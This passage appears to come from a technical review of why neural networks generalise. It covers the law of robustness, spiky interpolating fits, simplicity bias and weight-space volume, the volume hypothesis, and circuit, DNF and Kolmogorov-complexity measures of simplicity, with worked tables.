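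Trained networks are often much steeper than this. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. If a score falls from 1 to 0 when the input moves by 0.1, the slope must be at least 10 somewhere along the way. The attack in Chang and colleagues' tests lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, so the network has steep slopes near roughly half of the images.

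Random noise does not reveal these slopes, so a score can be stable under noise and still fail under attack. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, with weights of equal size. If every number changes by the same small amount, the score moves about 55 times (√3,072) as far when an attacker chooses whether each number goes up or down as it typically does when the directions are random.

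Bubeck and Sellke showed that small networks must have steep slopes if they fit noisy data closely. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow. Its Lipschitz constant L is then at least about

√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise. A fit of any kind needs about n parameters, but a fit with L near 1 needs about nd.

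The proof starts with a single function. Over many kinds of high-dimensional data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost constant, so the chance that it matches n random labels of both kinds is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

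For the 60,000 handwritten digits, nd (the number of images times the number of pixels in each) is 47 million. But digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a smooth fit needs between one and ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack rose from 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around three million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than networks trained to resist attacks had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke describe these comparisons as highly speculative.

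Later work has generalized the theorem. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the data's distribution. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. It also restates the original bound with explicit constants, including a division by 512. For the handwritten digits and a network with 100,000 parameters, the smallest Lipschitz constant that the bound allows is 0.04 or less, which any useful classifier exceeds anyway. The law is therefore more useful for describing how the required Lipschitz constant grows than for estimating it for a particular network.

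It also rules out smoothness only for small networks that fit the noise, and doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. The requirement doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

### Spikes at the data points

A steep fit can still predict well. Suppose the true function is a gentle curve and each training answer is off by about 0.5. A fit could follow the true curve almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point to reach the noisy answer. New inputs would rarely land on a spike, so the predictions would be good. A smoother fit through the same points has to stay off the true curve for a longer stretch around each one, which makes its predictions between them less accurate.

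The table shows the effect of adding 15 triangular needles of height 0.5 to a flat line of length 1.

| Half-width of each needle | Average squared error | Steepest slope | Gradient energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 50 | 750 |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 500 | 7,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 5,000 | 75,000 |

As the needles get thinner, the error approaches zero while both measures of roughness grow without limit. With three or more inputs, the needles' contribution to gradient energy also approaches zero, because the squared slope of a needle of radius r grows as 1/r² while its share of the space shrinks as r³ or faster. Bubeck and Sellke mention that a function can fit all the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, which is why their law must use the steepest slope. A learner that minimised only the average gradient energy over all inputs could learn nothing and return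 a constant with needles.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, proved that such needles can be necessary when the number of input variables is fixed. If a fit follows the noise but is not much rougher than the smallest-norm fit of a common type of kernel, its error never falls to zero, however much data there is. The result extends to very wide ReLU networks whose weights barely move. When the researchers added a very narrow kernel to an ordinary one, the resulting fit passed through every noisy point and still converged to the true function at nearly the best possible rate.

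Haas and colleagues got the same effect in a network by adding a tiny, fast wave to each ReLU, with a height of 0.014 and about 16 cycles per unit of input. The network had 20,000 hidden units and trained on 15 noisy points from a circle. An ordinary ReLU network fitted all the points but predicted badly between them. The modified network also fitted them all, and its predictions were close to the best possible. The waves from different units added up to spikes at the training points and mostly cancelled elsewhere. When the researchers removed the waves after training, a smooth curve remained.

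A network can therefore generalise well without being smooth, but the researchers had to redesign the units to achieve this. Their experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks generalise by forming spikes. Spikes at the training points also wouldn't explain adversarial examples, because attackers can also make those from images outside the training set.

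## Short descriptions and the volume of weight space

In modular addition, sparse parity and the spiky fits, networks generalise without being smooth in the raw input. Skalse and his co-authors start from a different property, a function's volume, defined as the probability that random weights compute it. They argue that functions with large volumes have short descriptions, that random networks are strongly biased towards such functions, and that training finds a function with probability roughly proportional to its volume. A theorem supports the first claim, while the other two depend on experiments.

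### Program length and compressed length

One can write any function from seven bits to one bit as a string of 128 bits, by listing its output for every input in numerical order. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints its string. Few functions have short programs, because there are far fewer short programs than functions. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its string.

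No procedure can compute K(f) for every function, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them. One can therefore find a short program without being sure that no shorter one exists. Researchers instead use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. The string 010101… gives the words 0 and 1 and then one long word, because everything after the first two digits repeats what came earlier. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, count the words in the string and in its reverse, average the two counts, and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For constant strings, they use the logarithm alone. This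 definition gives the following values for functions of seven bits.

| Function of 7 bits | Words | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 7 |
| Copy of the first or last bit | 3 | 21 |
| Copy of any other bit | 4 | 28 |
| Parity | 13 | 91 |
| Typical random function | about 21 | about 150 |

Parity has a very short program, but its Lempel-Ziv complexity is more than halfway to that of a random function because the method only detects repeated stretches. The method also gives a higher complexity for copying the second bit than for copying the first, although the two functions differ only in the order of the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect of this order negligible in most cases.

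### Why a large volume implies a short description

Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Let each of its two weights be −1 or 1, and let its constant be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. There are 16 settings. Four of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The other eight each compute a different function, such as "and" or "or". The two constant functions therefore have volume 1/4 each, and the other eight functions have volume 1/16 each.

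The link between volume and program length takes three steps.

1. Write a program that goes through every setting of the weights, works out which function each one computes, and keeps a tally. The program has to describe the network and the allowed weights, but it doesn't have to mention any particular function.
2. Use the tally to give every function a codeword, with shorter codewords for larger volumes. A standard method due to Claude Shannon gives a function with volume P(f) a codeword of at most −log₂ P(f) + 1 bits. In the example, each constant function gets two bits and each of the others gets four.
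3. Add one function's codeword to the program, which can now look up that function and print it.

The result is a program for f, so the shortest program for f is no longer than this one. If c is the length of the tallying program plus one, then K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, or

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Skalse calls this the Levin bound, after the mathematician Leonid Levin. A function with a long shortest program cannot have a large volume.

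A function with a short description can still have a small volume. In the example, copying the first input has a very short program, but no setting of the weights computes it, so its volume is zero. The codeword is only one description of a function, and there may be a much shorter one that has nothing to do with the network. Levin's coding theorem bounds a function's probability from both above and below because it concerns a general-purpose computer running random programs. The computer may happen to run the shortest program for f, so f has a probability of at least 2^(−K(f)). Network weights are not programs in a general-purpose language, so this lower bound does not apply to them. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that in systems of this kind many outputs are far less probable than their complexity would suggest.

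However, random weights seldom compute such functions. The quantities 2^(−K(f)) add up to at most 1 over all functions, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Functions whose volume is at least 2^k times smaller than 2^(−K(f)) therefore have a combined volume of at most 2^(−k). *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that these outputs come from simple sets of inputs, which for a network means weights that follow a pattern, and most random weights don't. This agrees with Mingard's expectation that simple functions of small volume exist but are rare, though these few may include functions that people want networks to learn.

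The bound also doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions. If every function of seven bits had the same volume, 2^(−128), the bound would still hold, because no function needs a program much longer than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument predicts the form of any bias without proving that there is one.

For functions this small, the strict bound has no content at all. A tallying program of only a hundred characters takes 800 bits, so c is far larger than any possible K(f). Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, proposed a usable version,

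P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃ is a computable stand-in such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the system but not on f. They argue that it holds for many systems that turn inputs into outputs, and that most random inputs give outputs with probabilities close to this limit. One example is the way an RNA sequence determines the molecule's folded shape.

The proof counts weight settings, so it strictly covers only weights with finitely many possible values. Computers store weights to a fixed number of digits, and Skalse agreed that the bound applies to real networks in that sense, though he wasn't sure this was the most informative way to look at them. Another participant in the discussion thought it would be straightforward to extend the bound to continuous weights. The proof does use only the table of volumes, which a program could also approximate for continuous weights.

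Nothing in the three steps is specific to neural networks, and one commenter objected that the argument would apply to any machine learning algorithm. Skalse replied that the argument requires many settings for each function, a simple rule that maps settings to functions, and some bias in that rule, and that not every method has all three. But he conceded that it applies in the same way to every network architecture, although architectures clearly differ in their inductive biases. The bound therefore cannot explain why convolutional networks copy their input better than fully connected ones.

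### Sampling networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for a bias by drawing random weights for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. Such a network has about 2,000 weights and can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice.

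Some functions appeared far more often than others. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1 per cent of all draws. Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the weight distribution had little effect. The researchers estimate that volumes range over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples can cover only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolated from the formula.

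They then trained the network on part of a function's table and tested it on the rest. When the target function was simple, the network did much better than a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training part. On random targets it did no better, and sometimes slightly worse.

Volume can also limit the error on new inputs. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights give the correct answer on all m training examples. A learner that keeps drawing weights until they fit will need about 1/P(U) draws. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes all m examples with a probability of about e^(−εm), so a bad function is unlikely to pass within that many draws if ε is much larger than

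ln(1/P(U)) / m.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a rigorous version of this limit to image datasets reduced to two classes, using 10,000 training examples. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the limit was 13.4 per cent and the actual error was 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 48.5 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the actual error was 32.0 per cent. The limits tracked the errors as the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones. But the limit applies to training only if training produces each function with probability proportional to its volume.

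These experiments don't settle whether random networks favour short descriptions or smoothness. Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity, the researchers tried the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, the balance between 0s and 1s in its outputs, and two measures of how often flipping input bits changes the output. Volume was correlated with all of them. The balance of outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because errors still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity among targets that output 1 on exactly half of all inputs. Errors among these targets also rose with a measure of sensitivity based on flipping one or two bits.

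Smooth functions are compressible, so a network that favoured only smoothness would also appear to favour short descriptions. A participant in the forum discussion asked whether networks prefer functions that are compressible in some other way. Answering this would require functions with short programs and high sensitivity, which random sampling rarely produces.

### Making the bias weaker or stronger

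In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tried to change the bias towards simple functions while keeping the task fixed, because a correlation between volume and simplicity doesn't show that the bias causes good generalisation. They used ten-layer networks with S-shaped tanh units. If the random weights are large enough, such a network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias weakens. In ReLU networks, larger weights barely change the bias.

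The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, using starting weights with a standard deviation of either 1 or 8. On simple targets, the networks with larger starting weights made far more errors on the other 64 inputs. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both groups did badly on the most complex ones. Networks with small starting weights usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with large starting weights usually learned more complex ones.

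Even with large weights, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias is still too weak to make a random network likely to be simple, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each of these functions has a volume of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the volume instead falls as 2^(−0.9K), the chance of complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), so a complexity of 120 is about a thousand times as likely as a complexity of 20.

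Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained networks from these chances without simulating any training. They multiplied the chance of each level of complexity by the probability that the best functions at that level would fit the training examples. The predictions were close to the results of training for both sizes of weights. Fully connected networks showed a similar pattern on real images. After training on 1,000 images of digits or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, those with larger starting weights or more layers made more errors on new images.

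This is the best evidence that the bias in random networks affects generalisation, but it doesn't separate simplicity from smoothness. A network in the chaotic regime responds strongly to small changes in its input, so its functions are less smooth as well as less compressible. For the images, complexity was measured as the proportion of inputs that had a neighbour with a different label, which is also a measure of roughness.

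Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that the bias towards simple functions depends on the network's components. They measured the complexity of untrained networks' functions by the frequencies they contain, by the degree of a polynomial that matches them, and by how well their outputs compress. The first two measures are closely related to smoothness. ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation all contribute to the bias. Other components can produce networks biased towards almost any level of complexity, so the bias towards simplicity is a property of popular designs and not of neural networks in general.

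The stand-in for program length also depends on an arbitrary choice. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any one string, a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as one likes. He adds that every probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length. For example, if description length is the length of the codewords in the second step above, every network favours functions with short descriptions. The finding of Mingard and colleagues is informative because they used a compression method that nobody designed for networks. Sterkenburg calls their result interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it helps to treat the compression method as a proxy for a universal measure of simplicity.

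### Whether training follows volume

Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, so it could favour functions with small volumes. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran an early test of this on their seven-bit network. Plain stochastic gradient descent failed to fit the training data, but two variants fit it and found individual functions about as often as expected from the functions' volumes, with some scatter.

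The 2021 paper that Skalse co-wrote, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended this to handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The researchers trained networks many times from different random weights and recorded how each one labelled a fixed set of test items. They treated two networks as computing the same function if all their labels matched. They could then count how often training found each function.

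The researchers then needed the probability of each function among random networks that fit the training data. Sampling random weights until some fit the data would take far too long, so they used an approximation. As a random network becomes very wide, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process, from which they could estimate the probability of a set of labels.

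The two probabilities were correlated over many orders of magnitude, for several architectures and variants of gradient descent, and they agreed best for the most likely functions. A reader on the forum objected that many plots showed large differences and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. After further study, the reader accepted that most of the inductive bias comes from volume, but noted that the evidence could not rule out a small contribution from gradient descent.

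Skalse agreed that the step size, the batch size and the length of training have some effect. He also pointed out that the match depends on the starting weights and would fail if they were all zero. He explained the match by saying that a function with a large volume probably also has a large region of starting weights from which gradient descent reaches it.

Others have tested the idea without assuming very wide networks. Chiang and colleagues (2022) gave the name "volume hypothesis" to the claim that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. Peleg and Hein (2024) tested it by guess and check, drawing random weights until a network fit every training example. These networks generalised worse than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, and only the trained networks improved when made wider. But guess and check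 is so slow that they could use only two classes and at most 32 training examples.

Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with larger training sets. They estimated volumes with a technique from molecular simulation. In many of their tasks, most of the weights that fit the data generalised about as well as those found by carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent, or better. In one task, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

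Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement, and tested sizes in between. They used small convolutional networks in which every weight is −1 or 1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. They wanted to know how many of these fit the training images perfectly at each level of accuracy on new images.

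Their method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, estimates such numbers with a random walk. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of how many networks have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Each step flips a few weights and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

where A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the change. After every step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for its current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1. This pushes the walk away from common accuracies and towards rare ones. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and continues, until the estimates settle. The longest run took 645 hours.

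The number of networks peaked so sharply at one test accuracy that a randomly chosen fit would almost certainly be close to the peak. The table compares the peak with gradient descent for the smallest network. The last column is the error rate of random fits divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Accuracy of random fits | Accuracy with gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
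|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks with more data, which would reconcile the earlier results. They tested three networks on two data sets with both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent, for a total of 12 comparisons. The advantage shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four.

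The gap in percentage points may overstate the trend, because any two methods must come closer together as both approach 100 per cent. Measured by the ratio of errors, full-batch gradient descent's advantage was larger at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on the digits, but smaller for all three on the clothing. At 600 images, random fits labelled 65 to 77 per cent of new images correctly, while guessing would get 10 per cent, so volume accounts for much of the accuracy. But gradient descent still added some accuracy in every case. The networks were small and their weights had only two values, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary networks.

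### The volume of the identity function

Skalse did not calculate the volume of the identity function, but it can be calculated exactly for a fully connected network with one layer. Suppose the bits are −1 and 1, each output is the sign of a weighted sum of all d inputs with no added constant, and every weight is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Output i copies bit i on every input only if the weight between them is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other d − 1 weights, since the other terms in the sum may all have the opposite sign to bit i. This has probability 1/(2 · d!), where d! = 1 × 2 × … × d.

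Each output has its own weights, so luck with one output doesn't help with the next, and the probabilities multiply. The volume of copying all d bits is

(1 / (2 · d!))^d.

In a convolutional layer with a filter of three shared weights and zeros beyond the ends of the string, the middle weight only has to outweigh its two neighbours. This happens with probability 1/12 and has to happen only once, however long the string is. A locally connected layer also gives each output just three inputs, or two at the ends, but each output has its own weights.

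| One-layer network | Volume of copying 4 bits | Volume of copying 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 × 10^(−7) | 2 × 10^(−69) |
| Locally connected | 4 × 10^(−4) | 1 × 10^(−10) |
| Convolutional | 1/12 | 1/12 |

A residual connection has an even larger effect. If the fully connected layer adds its input to the weighted sums, and its weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, it copies ten bits with probability 1. Without the connection, the range of the weights makes no difference, because shrinking all the weights equally leaves the sign of every sum unchanged.

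In deeper networks, the outputs share hidden units, so their probabilities no longer simply multiply. But a symmetry still limits the identity's volume. If the first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around zero, then neither reordering the inputs nor swapping the two values of an input bit changes how likely the network is to compute a given function. The identity on ten bits therefore has the same volume as every function that reorders its input bits, inverts some of them, or does both. There are 10! × 2^10 such functions, about 3.7 billion, and their volumes cannot add up to more than 1. So the identity has a volume of at most one in 3.7 billion in a fully connected network of any depth. For images of 784 black or white pixels, the limit is about 2^(−7,197).

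This confirms Skalse's claim that the identity has a small volume despite its short program. A typical reordering of 784 pixels takes thousands of bits to describe, yet the function that applies it has the same volume as the identity. The two functions also have the same average sensitivity, so in fully connected networks volume behaves more like smoothness than like program length in this respect.

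Whether training finds the identity depends on how its volume compares with the volumes of the other functions that fit the training data, so a small volume doesn't by itself mean that training will fail. The identity's volume in the one-layer network is about 2^(−228), but there are 2^10,240 functions from ten bits to ten bits, so their average volume is at most 2^(−10,240).

One can calculate this for the last output with ten-bit numbers, writing the bits as −1 and 1 and adding to the unit a constant drawn from the same range as the weights. Of the settings that give the right answer for all 512 even numbers, about one in 1,020 also copies the last bit of every odd number. The same proportion gives every odd number the answer that is right for even numbers. In all the other settings, the last output for an odd number depends on its other bits.

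With bits written as 0 and 1, 64 per cent of the settings that fit the even numbers always output 0 for the last bit, as Marcus's networks did, and only about one in 2.5 million copies the last bit of every odd number. But in a convolutional layer with a shared filter of three weights, any setting that copies all the even numbers also copies the odd ones, because the even numbers already contain every combination of three bits elsewhere in the string.

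Volume therefore predicts that the fully connected layer will fail and the convolutional one will succeed under either encoding of the bits. Volume and smoothness differ in how they predict the failure will look. A learner that minimises average sensitivity would always answer 0 under both encodings, while a learner that follows volume would usually answer 0 when the bits are written as 0 and 1, but not under the other encoding.

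## Circuit size and program length as measures of simplicity

Program length doesn't measure how large a network must be to compute the same thing. A program can repeat a procedure a million times with only a few extra characters. A network that passes its input forward once needs separate units for each repetition, unless there is a shortcut, such as adding a million once instead of adding 1 a million times. If each repetition takes 100 simple operations and there is no shortcut, the network needs 100 million operations.

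One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that such procedures have low Kolmogorov complexity but a large circuit size. Skalse had written that he expected fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits, or something very close to that. Another forum post, *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, argues that the link between networks and programs is probably less precise than the one that might exist between networks and circuits, because a short program can run for a long time.

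### Counting gates and literals

A circuit consists of gates that each compute "and", "or" or "not". The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. Four gates are enough to compute "exactly one of a and b": an "or", an "and", a "not" and a final "and".

DNF size measures a more restricted kind of formula, called disjunctive normal form. Such a formula joins clauses with "or", and each clause joins literals with "and". A literal is a bit or its opposite. For example, "exactly one" becomes "(a and not b) or (not a and b)". The size is the number of literals in the shortest such formula, counting repeats, which is 4 here. The definition used below also allows a single "not" in front of the whole formula.

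The table scores the test functions on ten-bit inputs. For modular addition, the input is two five-bit numbers and the modulus is 32. The Python expressions give only a rough estimate of program length, because exact Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The gate counts come from simple hand-built circuits, so smaller circuits may exist. For functions with several outputs, the DNF size is the total over separate formulas, one for each output.

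| Function | Python expression | Gates | DNF size | Average sensitivity of each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `s` | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Parity | `s.count('1')%2` | 36 | 5,120 | 10 |
| Palindrome recognition | `s==s[::-1]` | 24 | 20 | 0.625 |
| Addition modulo 32 | `(a+b)%32` | 39 | 732 | 2 to 3.9 |

All four functions have small circuits. In a circuit with 70 gates, each gate is one of three types and takes each input from one of at most 80 places, so there are fewer than 2^1,003 such circuits. There are 2^1,024 functions from ten bits to one bit, so fewer than one in a million has a circuit this small.

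Parity needs only a small circuit because a chain of gates can track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A DNF formula cannot reuse intermediate results in this way, so it needs a separate clause for each of the 512 strings with an odd number of 1s, and each clause must mention all ten bits. Putting a "not" in front of the formula shortens palindrome recognition, which would otherwise take 320 literals, because the formula then only has to list the ways one of the five pairs of bits can fail to match.

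Circuit size poorly predicts what gradient descent learns. A circuit of only 196 gates can compute parity on 50 bits, but ordinary training has practically no chance of learning it. DNF size is large for parity, which matches its difficulty, but it is also 1,260 for a majority vote on ten bits, which a single unit can compute and networks learn easily.

### DNF size in two-layer networks

In one kind of network, DNF size measures exactly what the network has to represent. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier et al., 2025) introduced a two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) describes it in more detail. Each hidden unit represents one clause. For "a and not b", the unit has weight 1 on a, −1 on b and 0 on every other bit. With a suitable constant,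 this ReLU unit outputs 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes the "or" of the clauses, and a global sign can reverse the answer.

Every literal therefore takes one nonzero weight, whose square is 1. The smallest possible sum of squared first-layer weights for a function equals its DNF size.

Mingard randomly set the weights of a neural network with four binary inputs 100 million times. The network produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with a small disjunctive normal form (DNF) appeared far more often, and constant functions were the most common. Parity functions were rarer than other functions of the same DNF size, so DNF size alone does not determine a function's volume in weight space.

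The next experiments trained networks on up to 96 of the 128 seven-bit strings. Gradient descent doesn't work directly on weights that can take only three values, so Mingard used a random search that tends to accept changes that reduce the error. Without a penalty on the weights, the search eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than guessing on parities of six or seven. A small penalty improved the results for parities of up to four bits. On four-bit parity, the network reached perfect accuracy by finding the shortest formula, which has eight clauses and 32 literals.

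On seven-bit parity, more training data lowered accuracy on new strings. A likely reason is that the network tends to give neighbouring strings the same answer, which is always wrong for parity.

By DNF size, recognising ten-bit palindromes is simpler than the four-bit parity that these networks learned, although Skalse named palindromes as a hard case. The prediction might not hold for ordinary networks, whose weights can take many values and whose units can compute functions like majority directly.

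### Circuit size in residual networks

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates weights to circuits in deeper networks with continuous weights. The networks are ResNets, which have a residual connection around each layer. The circuits receive and return numbers in binary and only have to approximate the target function to within some error ε. As ε shrinks, the number of gates needed grows at most as

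ε^(−γ),

where γ depends on the function. If γ is 4, halving the error can take 16 times as many gates.

The theory concerns functions with γ above 2. Jacot calls this the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, because estimating an average by random sampling takes about ε^(−2) samples. In this regime, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. The set of functions with small circuits is therefore approximately convex, meaning that a mixture of two such functions also has a fairly small circuit. Convex problems are usually much easier to optimise, whereas no known method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than trying every circuit.

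For networks, Jacot starts from a sum over all the weights θᵢ,

Σ |θᵢ| ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖,

where the second factor is the typical effect on the output of a small change in the weight. A large weight adds little to this sum if the output barely depends on it. The proof uses a more complicated measure, R. If R is small, one can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections without changing the output by more than ε, and turn the remaining network into a circuit of roughly that size. In the other direction, Jacot combines a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one network.

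Turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so 1,000 gates could become a million. Minimising R therefore finds a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible, apart from factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

Both directions of the result involve smoothness. A network with small R must compute a Hölder continuous function, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times some power of the change in input. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a tiny circuit but is not Hölder continuous. Conversely, many smooth functions of 100 inputs need enormous circuits. Jacot therefore concludes that R measures a mixture of smoothness and ease of computation.

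Of the two, ease of computation matters more for the amount of data needed. For functions with γ = 4, Jacot's bound on the squared error shrinks as N^(−1/3) with N examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. This rate is the same for any number of input dimensions, so the bound avoids the curse of dimensionality, which affects learners that assume only smoothness.

None of this shows that training minimises R, which differs from the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises. Parity on many bits is again a counterexample to a simple reading of the theory, because a small network can compute it by adding the bits and applying a zigzag function to the total.

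### Program length in looped transformers

A circuit cannot reuse its gates, but a network that applies the same layer repeatedly can. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a transformer that passes its own output through one block of layers again and again, with room for one more symbol at each pass. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. For any computable function f with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest sum of squared weights, divided by δ², behaves like

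K / log₂ K

as K grows. The ratio of the two quantities approaches 1. Every nonzero weight has a size of at least δ, so the sum of squares divided by δ² is never less than the number of nonzero weights. Musat proves the result with two reductions.

1. From weights to a program. Remove every unit that has no nonzero incoming weights, then list the nonzero weights that remain. If there are N of them, giving the position of each takes about log₂ N bits, while its value takes only a few. A short additional program reads the list and simulates the transformer. The function therefore has a program of about N log₂ N bits, so N cannot be much smaller than K/log₂ K.
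2. From a program to weights. Store the shortest program in a square table of weights that are all 0 or δ. The pattern of nonzero weights carries the information, and each nonzero weight can carry almost log₂ K bits because it could have been in so many other places. A small circuit reads one entry of the table per pass, using one counter for the row and one for the column. The rest of the transformer acts as a general-purpose computer and runs the program.

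*Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* also relates networks with unlimited running time to logical rules, but it shows only that the sizes of the two are polynomially related, while Musat's result gives the exact leading term.

This term can be far too low for programs of realistic length. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the table in Musat's construction has about 375,000 nonzero weights. For a trillion bits, the construction still uses about twice as many nonzero weights as the formula gives. The identity function and the other test functions have very short programs, so a theorem about what happens as K grows can't be used to compare them.

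The theorem also covers only the smallest possible weights, and no training method can always find them. A method that did could be used to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible in general. Weight decay favors smaller weights, but training may still stop at weights much larger than the smallest possible.

The result also does not carry over to randomly drawn weights. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. The theorem therefore supports the explanation that networks learn simple functions because training prefers small weights, but not the separate explanation that simple functions take up a large volume of weight space.

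Finally, the theorem requires a network that can loop. An ordinary fully connected network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run a program for as many steps as the program may need. A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which is another form of looping.

### Which measures predict the failure to copy

The new measures can also be applied to the earlier experiments on copying, which these results don't cover. For the last bit of even numbers, copying and always returning 0 both take no gates, so circuit size doesn't predict which one a network will learn. Copying the bit takes one literal in a DNF and the constant takes none, so DNF size favours the constant, which Marcus's networks learned. Average sensitivity also favours the constant, so DNF size adds little to the smoothness explanation here.

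Skalse's own explanation was that the identity has no simple representation in a fully connected network. But it does have one if simplicity is measured by the number of units or weights. A pair of ReLU units can copy a number with only two nonzero weights in each of two layers, according to *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025). Copying 784 pixels this way takes 3,136 nonzero weights, while a fully connected network may have millions. The network can't express "copy every input" once instead of separately for each input, but this only restates the fact that it doesn't share weights.

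Counting the weights that a given design must use gives clearer predictions when the training set is a single picture of a 7.

| Network | Cheaper in nonzero weights | Shorter program | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected | Always return the 7 | Copy | Always return the 7 |
| Shallow convolutional | Copy | Copy | Roughly copy |
| 20-layer convolutional | Copy | Copy | Always return the 7 |

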